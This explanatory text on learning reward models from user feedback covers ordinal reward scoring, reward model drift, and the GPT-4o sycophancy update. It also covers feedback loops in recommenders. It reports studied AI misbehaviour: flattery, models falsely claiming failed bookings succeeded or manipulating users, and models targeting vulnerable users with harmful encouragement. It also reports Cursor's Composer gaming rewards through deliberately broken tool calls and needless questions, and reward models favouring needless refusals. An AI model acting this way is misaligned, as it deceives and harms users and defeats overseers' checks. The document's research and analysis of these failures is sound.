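The added examples enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positives, or roughly 30% of the final dataset. In the first sample, only one clear reaction in 18 was positive. The instructions for step 3 may explain much of the difference, because they allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the reply itself when a message was unclear, marking a good reply as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some labels therefore probably record a language model's opinion, although the method is meant to learn from users.

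### Scoring one reply at a time

The four remaining levels have an order, so Peng and colleagues number them from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction) and use *ordinal regression*. The reward model estimates three probabilities, that the label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3:

```
loss  = − Σ over k = 1, 2, 3 of   log P(y > k)        if the true label is above k
                                  log (1 − P(y > k))  otherwise

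score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)
```

Suppose the model gives a reply about the printer's lights the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, which is the average level the model expects. The loss depends on how the customer really reacted:

| True label | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1, rejection | 3.32 |
| 2, correction of an error | 1.13 |
| 3, positive engagement | 0.72 |
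| 4, clear satisfaction | 2.92 |

Training therefore penalises a prediction that is off by two levels much more than one that is off by one. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a WildReward score of 2.6 is supposed to mean the same thing for any request, so a company could use one cut-off for all its conversations. On 948 held-out WildChat replies, WildReward separated good reactions from bad ones much better than conventional reward models. The test favours WildReward because the test labels came from a simplified version of the procedure that labelled its training data, though two of the researchers also checked them by hand.

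The gap between two replies' scores was a good indicator of how reliable WildReward's judgement was. In one test, the scores differed by more than 0.2 in about half of the pairs, and WildReward picked the better reply in 87% of those. A company could accept these judgements and have a person judge the closer pairs.

### Where WildReward wins and loses

The table compares the larger of the team's two models, which has 8 billion parameters, with whichever of eight conventional reward models did best on each test. Some of the eight have 70 billion parameters, and no single one did best on every test.

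| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

The two tests WildReward wins both measure whether a model prefers correct answers, and one includes distracting differences in style. Peng and colleagues suggest WildReward does well on these because real users object to long answers that turn out to be wrong. On RewardBench, it beats only one of the eight other models. It comes fifth of the nine at predicting which answer people prefer, which is odd for a model trained on people's reactions. This could be partly because its training labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessments of quality.

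Models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently better, even when the amount of data stayed the same. This gives a company with many customers an advantage over one that relies on a small group of annotators.

The team also used WildReward to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B, with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. WildReward scored several replies to each of 20,000 prompts, and the best and worst formed the pair. The policy's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the replies. When the pairs were generated before training began, the policy averaged only 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between those fixed replies and the ones the policy writes as it trains. The comparison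 is not quite fair, because the fixed version also chose from four replies per prompt instead of eight.

### Complaints about correct refusals

Suppose a customer asks the support agent how to disable the safety switch on a laser printer. The agent refuses, and the customer writes "useless". Read literally, the comment is a rejection and gets the lowest label.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of such labels by retraining their smaller model without some of the corrections. Each test case pairs a reply that refuses with one that answers, and the table shows how often the reward model preferred the right one.

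| Training data | Refusing is right | Answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the 572 refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 labels are 0.3% of the data. They probably matter so much because few of the other examples contain a refusal. If nearly everyone who reacts to a refusal reacts badly, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving a low score to anything that sounds like "I can't help with that", whatever the request was. The corrected labels are the main evidence in the data that a refusal can be a good reply.

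This also explains why accuracy rose where answering was right. A model that always scores the answer above the refusal gets all of those cases right and every case that calls for refusal wrong. The corrections shifted this preference and also helped the model tell the two kinds of case apart, since the average of the two columns is 81% with them and 63% without. But the corrected model still scores a needless refusal above the answer in 28% of the harmless cases, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to refuse too often. Its accuracy on the dangerous requests is also fragile, falling by 22 points when the recovered positives were removed, although most of them presumably had nothing to do with refusals.

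Han and colleagues had the same problem with heart reactions. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals. One reason may be that users rarely put a heart on a refusal, and filtering cannot add the missing positive examples. The team instead added a separate safety reward model trained on experts' judgements. A support company could also have staff label its agent's refusals. WildReward's result suggests that a few hundred such labels could make a large difference.

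### Why reward models go out of date

Suppose the old support agent wrote numbered steps only for faults it had good information about, and customers often thanked it for those replies. A reward model trained on these records may learn that numbered steps indicate a good reply, as they did for the old agent. A new policy trained on its scores then writes numbered steps for every fault, including those it has no information about. The steps no longer indicate quality, but the reward model still scores them highly.

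Meta's records show how quickly a reward model's accuracy can fall. Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model on four successive batches of annotators' comparisons in late 2024 and tested each version on all four batches, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
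| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did about as badly on the next batch as on the one three months later, so each batch seems to have had its own patterns. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with a character, it scored between 50% and 51% on all later batches. Retraining restored accuracy on new data without reducing it on old data. Meta's users and product were also changing, so the new policies may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

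*Overoptimisation* happens when a policy keeps training on the scores of a reward model that has stopped being accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced what became the standard way to study it in 2023. A large "gold" reward model stands in for people. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's choices, and a policy trains on the smaller model's scores. Researchers can then follow both models' scores without paying for human labels. The smaller model's score keeps rising, while the gold score levels off or falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same setup to study repeated rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy.

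Meta saw overoptimisation in live use with version 12 of its characters. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. After release, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and the characters used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models' win rates, as a warning. The threshold is based on a single failure in eight public releases, but comparing two reward models trained on different data is an easy safeguard.

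### Reweighting old comparisons

The standard defence against overoptimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, but this penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. In July 2025, Ackermann and colleagues proposed another defence, which retrains the reward model on the same comparisons but gives more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy would be likely to produce.

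Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model cannot match human preferences perfectly everywhere. Training makes it most accurate on the replies that are common in its data. With unlimited comparisons from the old policy, it becomes the best possible fit for the old policy's replies, which is generally not the best fit for the new policy's. Importance weights, introduced earlier for evaluating policies, can correct this:

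```
w    = [ π_new(chosen|x) · π_new(rejected|x) ] / [ π_old(chosen|x) · π_old(rejected|x) ]

loss = average of  w · ( −log σ( R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected) ) )
```

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the chosen reply and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The method trains the policy for a while, reweights the comparisons, retrains the reward model on them and then resumes training the policy. At each stage, it also makes the current policy the new reference point for the penalty.

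The table shows how often each trained policy's output beat a reference answer, according to a gold reward model.

| Task and policy | Standard training | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
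| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and for the smallest model they persisted across three runs. The other results come from single runs, and no human evaluators judged any of the results. Training took 653 minutes instead of 549 in the one case the team timed.

It is less clear that the weights produced these gains. Weights for whole texts can become enormous because they multiply the probability ratios of every token. If the new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 100-token replies gets a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped the weight at ten and raised it to the power 0.001. That pair then gets a weight of 1.002, and a pair whose tokens are all less likely by the same factor gets 0.98, so the reward model trains on nearly the same data as it would without the weights.

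A test that changed one part at a time supports the same conclusion. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point for the penalty, with no new reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate test, different powers gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The weights did help in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the team used them at full strength.

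The method also needs the old policy's probability for every reply in the data. Ackermann and colleagues had these probabilities because they generated all the replies from one known model. If a log included them, the same idea would work for single replies with users' reactions, where the weight is just one ratio.

### Reweighting compared with fresh labels

Unlike reweighting, fresh labels on the new agent's replies can show how customers react to replies the old agent never wrote. Meta's December labels raised accuracy on the December batch from 61.9% to 74.2%. Ackermann and colleagues did not compare their reweighting method with training on newly labelled replies, so it is unknown how much of this benefit reweighting can provide.

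In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the expense of human labels. After each policy update, they paired the new policy's reply with the old one's and trained the reward model to prefer the new reply. The reward model's average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The policy trained with it won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 47.2% for a policy trained by repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. The method's weakness is that it assumes each update improved the policy. If the policy has learned to write useless numbered steps, the method trains the reward model to score them higher. Shi and colleagues discard pairs where the reward model strongly prefers the old reply, but this check relies on the same reward model that caused the mistake.

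A deployed system can collect new labels more cheaply, since users react to it in every round. Zhao and colleagues' advertising system updates its reward model, which predicts clicks, after each deployment and trains the next policy on the predictions. In tests with simulated users, performance improved over successive rounds. Errors in the reward model still reduced revenue, as a policy trained on the predictions earned 23% less than one trained directly on the simulated users' feedback.

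Users' reactions are a poor way to check a reward model, because normally only one person reacts to each reply. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs. When they tested a reward model against the choice of one randomly picked annotator, training appeared to raise its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A company could therefore train on users' reactions, which are plentiful, and pay for a small set of comparisons on which several annotators agree after each release. With 400 such comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point fall like the one Meta saw between batches.

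## User feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour

Fresh labels can update an outdated reward model, but they do not help when users rate the wrong behaviour more highly. Suppose the support agent tries to book an engineer and the booking tool returns an error that the customer cannot see. If the agent admits the failure, 30% of customers give it a thumbs-up. If it claims that the engineer is on the way, 80% do. With 100 ratings of each reply, the standard error is four or five percentage points. A million ratings of each would reduce it to about 0.05 points, but training on them would still reward the false claim more than the admission.

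Three separate faults can make feedback misleading, and more data of the same kind cures none of them.

| Fault | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Users like something that is bad for them | The agent praises a customer's plan to open a laser printer while it is plugged in | A more precise measure of how popular the praise is |
| Users cannot see what the system did | The agent reports a booking that failed | More thumbs-up for bookings that do not exist |
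| The pipeline drops or miscounts outcomes | The company discards every conversation in which the agent crashed | More conversations, but still no crashes |

*Feedback gaming* means getting good ratings by influencing or misleading the person who gives them. The praise and the false booking are both examples, and unlike the deliberate poisoning described earlier, neither requires anyone to intend harm. The discarded crashes mislead no customer, and engineers can fix that fault by changing their code.

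### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

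As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the scores by 0.2 points towards the flattering one. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1 points, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1.

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests before release. It also did well in *A/B tests*, in which a random share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But these A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of reaction that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

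The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw the problem clearly and changed the model's system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

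### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI wrote, in what it called an early assessment, that the changes in combination "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that internal teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations users had liked. None of these accounts describes training the same model again without the thumbs signal, which would have measured how much that signal contributed.

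The April changes cannot explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described at the time as too sycophantic. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes earlier training of GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, so older user signals may also have contributed.

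Han and colleagues at Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. They trained three versions of an assistant, varying only the weight given to the model that predicts heart reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
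| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes did so in reply after reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

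This is strong evidence that training on real users' reactions can raise approval while making an assistant less helpful. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, and it does not measure what users thought of the messages that received no heart.

### How much flattery users want

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Given a choice of which to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

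Other research suggests that users do not always prefer a more sycophantic model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One group discussed policy questions with it and the other used it to improve emails. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than usual.

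These results are compatible, because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test. People may be content with roughly the amount of agreement they get now. In that case, training on ratings is dangerous mainly because it penalises attempts to make a model more accurate. The GPT-4o update's success in A/B tests does not show that users wanted more flattery either, since it changed several other things.

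A more serious problem is that users may approve of conversations that risk harming them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A language model flagged those that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and all three kinds had more thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average when the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values, often because they had come to regret it. One possible explanation is that people can't mark down a harm they haven't noticed. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and do not show how the same people would have rated a better reply.

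A conventional reward model may not correct this. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was harmful.

### Learning to target a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the effects of repeated training on ratings, five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and used language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest policy, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and retrained the policy on them. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky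 Optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings and so does not need pairs of replies.

| Setting | Why the ratings mislead | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants approval for something harmful, such as drug use or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The user cannot see that the booking tool failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
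| Advice on a risky choice, such as starting to smoke | The user enjoys the immediate result and rates later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model almost always behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

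In the therapy setting, the team then made only 2% of users vulnerable and had the rest reward responsible advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users while still advising the others well. It told them apart by the background information in their conversations, even when that information did not describe anyone as gullible.

A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 80% of ordinary users would give a thumbs-up to responsible advice and 10% to encouragement, while only 20% of vulnerable users would give one to responsible advice and 90% to encouragement.

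| Policy | Average approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Responsible advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable users raises average approval by only 1.4 points, so a dashboard would show a slight improvement. Within that group, however, approval rises by 70 points, and training on their conversations responds to this larger difference. A smaller group would provide fewer examples, but the incentive would be just as strong. If 0.2% of users were vulnerable, a service with a million conversations a week would still collect 2,000 examples a week.

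General tests could easily miss the change, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared.

### Why safety data and a judge helped only partly

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety examples to every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell very little. A likely reason is that a model can refuse the dangerous requests in the safety data and still encourage a vulnerable user whose conversation looks quite different. The safety examples did improve the model's scores on the general tests, which could make a harmful model look safer than it was.

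The team also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that the judge let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Because the filter had removed the obvious lies, the highest-rated replies that remained were manipulative ones the judge had missed.

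One version of the filter used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. This penalises only the behaviour the judge catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar risk in training models to be truthful, which can reward deception that is harder to detect.

### What simulated users can show

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. The results therefore show how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how often real people give them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting with risky choices is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so simulated users never faced the consequences of a bad reply, such as arriving at the airport without a ticket. The rating data from Claude suggests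 that some real users approve of harmful conversations, and Meta's test shows that a model can learn to exploit real reactions, but neither shows a model targeting vulnerable people in a live service.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study with similar settings, divides users into those who want validation for drinking, smoking or gambling and those who are open to being dissuaded. It reports that safety training can either reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed. A company therefore cannot assume a safeguard that worked in one product will work in another.

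### Using information the user lacks

OpenAI's later fixes used judgements that did not come from the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. In early live tests, sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Similarly, the few hundred corrected refusal labels discussed in the previous section gave the reward model a judgement that users' complaints did not contain.

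Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this correction displeased some users, who found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

To address failures that users cannot see, OpenAI gave the model tasks that required tools it had deliberately disabled, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. Because OpenAI had disabled the tools itself, it knew when a claim of success was false. In a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. The models also differed in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap. Lying about tools later increased with GPT-5.4, as described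 earlier, so the problem did not go away.

Another option is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which a user talks to the chatbot, makes a decision and sees a simulated result before rating the conversation. This reduces the reward for raising false hopes. A support company could use real outcomes by asking for the rating after the engineer's appointment. This would catch the false booking, but the ratings would take longer to arrive and fewer customers would probably respond. It would not help with harms that the customer never notices.

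### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer directly on users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights and releases the result if automated tests show no significant decline. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, the training data stays close to the current policy's behaviour.

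In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop in complaints. The gains are useful but modest, and the company published no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and so effectively scores 0. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting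 broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt has the better average score.

This remedy works better here than it did with the judge model because software can reliably identify an invalid tool call, whereas the judge had to recognise a subtle form of persuasion.

The other failure was harder to fix with a simple penalty. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was declining, and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply.

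### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to get away with. They reason that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done, so each attempt to cheat is in effect a bug report. Simulated training has its own problems, and Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on synthetic coding tasks. But the cases in this section only partly support the claim that real users make cheating harder to get away with.

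| Case | What the feedback showed | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Approval in A/B tests | Testers' doubts, then complaints after full release |
| Meta's goodbyes | 28% more hearts | Researchers read replies and counted the word "bye" |
| False bookings with simulated users | Better ratings | Researchers knew that the tool had failed |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Nothing, because the examples were discarded | Not reported |
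| Composer's needless questions | No penalty | Monitoring of how often the model edited code |

The GPT-4o update supports the claim best. OpenAI's own tests had missed the sycophancy, but vocal users complained at once, and OpenAI decided to act within two days of the full release. However, the complaints came after the update had reached everyone, and they contradicted the A/B test ratings. A pipeline that learned only from ratings would have kept making the model more sycophantic. The complaints also did not fix the milder sycophancy of the March version, which OpenAI made the default again.

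The booking experiment shows that the claim fails when users cannot see the error. They have nothing to report, and a good rating then rewards the lie. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, which it did not do in any of the five cases.

Programming is a favourable setting for user feedback because users can often see quickly whether code works. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough to discover that a program crashes. But a security flaw may stay hidden for months, so Cursor, which measures whether edits stay in the code, would still count an edit that contains one as a success.

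## When a system changes the data it later learns from

Even with accurate feedback, each version of a system affects the data that the next one learns from. Suppose the support agent tells every customer to restart the printer. After a few months, many customers restart it before asking for help, so the easy faults disappear from the records and restarting seems to have stopped working. A new version trained on these records drops the advice. Newer customers then never hear it, so the easy faults return to the records.

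This is a *self-caused shift*, a change in the data that would not have happened if a different policy had been running. A system can change its users, as here, or its environment, as when video makers produce more of whatever a recommender promotes. A language model also adds to the text that later models train on. An outside change, such as a software update from the printer maker, would have happened whatever the agent did. Companies usually respond to both kinds of change by retraining on recent data. Retraining adapts the system to an outside change, but after a self-caused shift, releasing the new version changes the data again.

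### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the standard theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the data that appears when the bank deploys model θ, then

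```
stable point:    θ_S = the θ that minimises  average loss of θ on D(θ_S)
optimal point:   θ_O = the θ that minimises  average loss of θ on D(θ)
```

At a stable point, no other model would do better on the data that the deployed model produces, so retraining returns the same model. To find the optimal point, the bank would have to judge each model on the data it would produce if deployed.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a site that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time in minutes is 1 + *e* × the deployed prediction. The video would get one minute on its merits, and each predicted minute adds *e* minutes through better placement. If the site retrains to minimise squared error on the latest data, the new prediction equals the latest average:

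```
next prediction = 1 + e × current prediction
```

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| *e* = 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | 15.9 | 57.3 |

With *e* at 0.5, the prediction settles at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With *e* at 1.1, it grows without limit, because each round moves it 10% further from the equation's stable point at −10. On a real site, the growth would stop at some ceiling, such as the length of the video.

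The general condition for retraining to converge is ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition in this example is *e* < 1.

The theorem also requires users to react smoothly. If drivers all avoid a road when an app predicts a jam and all take it when the app predicts no jam, each prediction makes itself false, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any assumption fails. Large neural networks do not have the required curvature, so the theorem helps explain why loops converge or diverge but cannot guarantee that a real product's loop will converge.

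Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can control strong feedback. If the site adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the right-hand side of the formula is divided by 1 + δ. With *e* at 1.1 and δ at 0.5, predictions settle at 2.5 minutes instead of growing without limit. That prediction is too low, since people would actually watch for 3.75 minutes, but a video with twice the merit settles at 5, so the ranking is right. Hardt concludes that even if clicks are 90% due to placement and 10% due to quality, retraining will eventually rank by quality.

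That conclusion assumes that placement helps every video equally. With the same penalty, a video with a merit of 2 that gains nothing from placement settles at 1.33. A video with a merit of 1 and an *e* of 1.1 settles at 2.5, so it ranks higher despite its lower merit. Hardt's more general formula allows for such cases. The conclusion also assumes that every video keeps appearing in the data, which is untrue if the recommender stops showing some of them.

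A company can estimate how strong the feedback is by comparing the predictions of three successive models. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.5, so the ratio of the two changes is *e* = 0.5. An outside change can distort this estimate. If the video's own appeal rose from 1 to 1.2 minutes before the second round, the second rise would be 0.7 and the feedback would look stronger than it is.

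### Why a stable point can be a bad one

A stable model accurately predicts the data that its own use produces, but the outcomes in that data may be bad. The bank's model can be stable because its high interest rates cause the defaults it predicts. The bank would then see accurate forecasts and have no reason to test a lower rate.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can even be the worst choice available. An invented example with the same mathematics is a company that offers up to 10 hours of live video support a day. Customers use 0.7 hours for every hour on offer, because people ask for help they know exists. Let the company's payoff be

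```
hours offered × hours used − (hours offered)² / 2
```

If the level of use were fixed, the company's best choice would be to offer exactly that many hours. The company starts at 10 hours, sees 7 hours of use and cuts the offer to 7. Use then falls to 4.9 hours, and the company keeps cutting until it offers nothing. Its payoff is then 0, whereas staying at 10 hours would have given 20. Each cut is the best choice for the latest data, and the loop meets the condition for convergence.

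Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are close together when the system's influence is weak. In the video-support example, their bound on the distance between the two is 14 hours, which is useless because the whole range is only 10 hours.

The optimal point may also be undesirable, because "optimal" in this theory usually means having the lowest prediction error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts the outcome of a biased coin, and its predictions increase the bias. The optimal model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A recommender could likewise reduce its error by making people's tastes more predictable, whether or not this benefits them.

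### Do recommenders narrow what people see?

A recommender that shows popular items collects clicks mostly on those items, and retraining on the clicks can make the items even more prominent. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found in simulations that repeating this loop made users' behaviour more alike. But the simulations in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) included a setting where feedback made users less alike.

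In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic simulation based on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. They tested eight recommenders, each retrained monthly for two simulated years. Simulated users picked from the system's top 20 items with a set probability and otherwise chose for themselves. Each user's choices became less varied over time in every condition, which the team attributes to the feedback loop.

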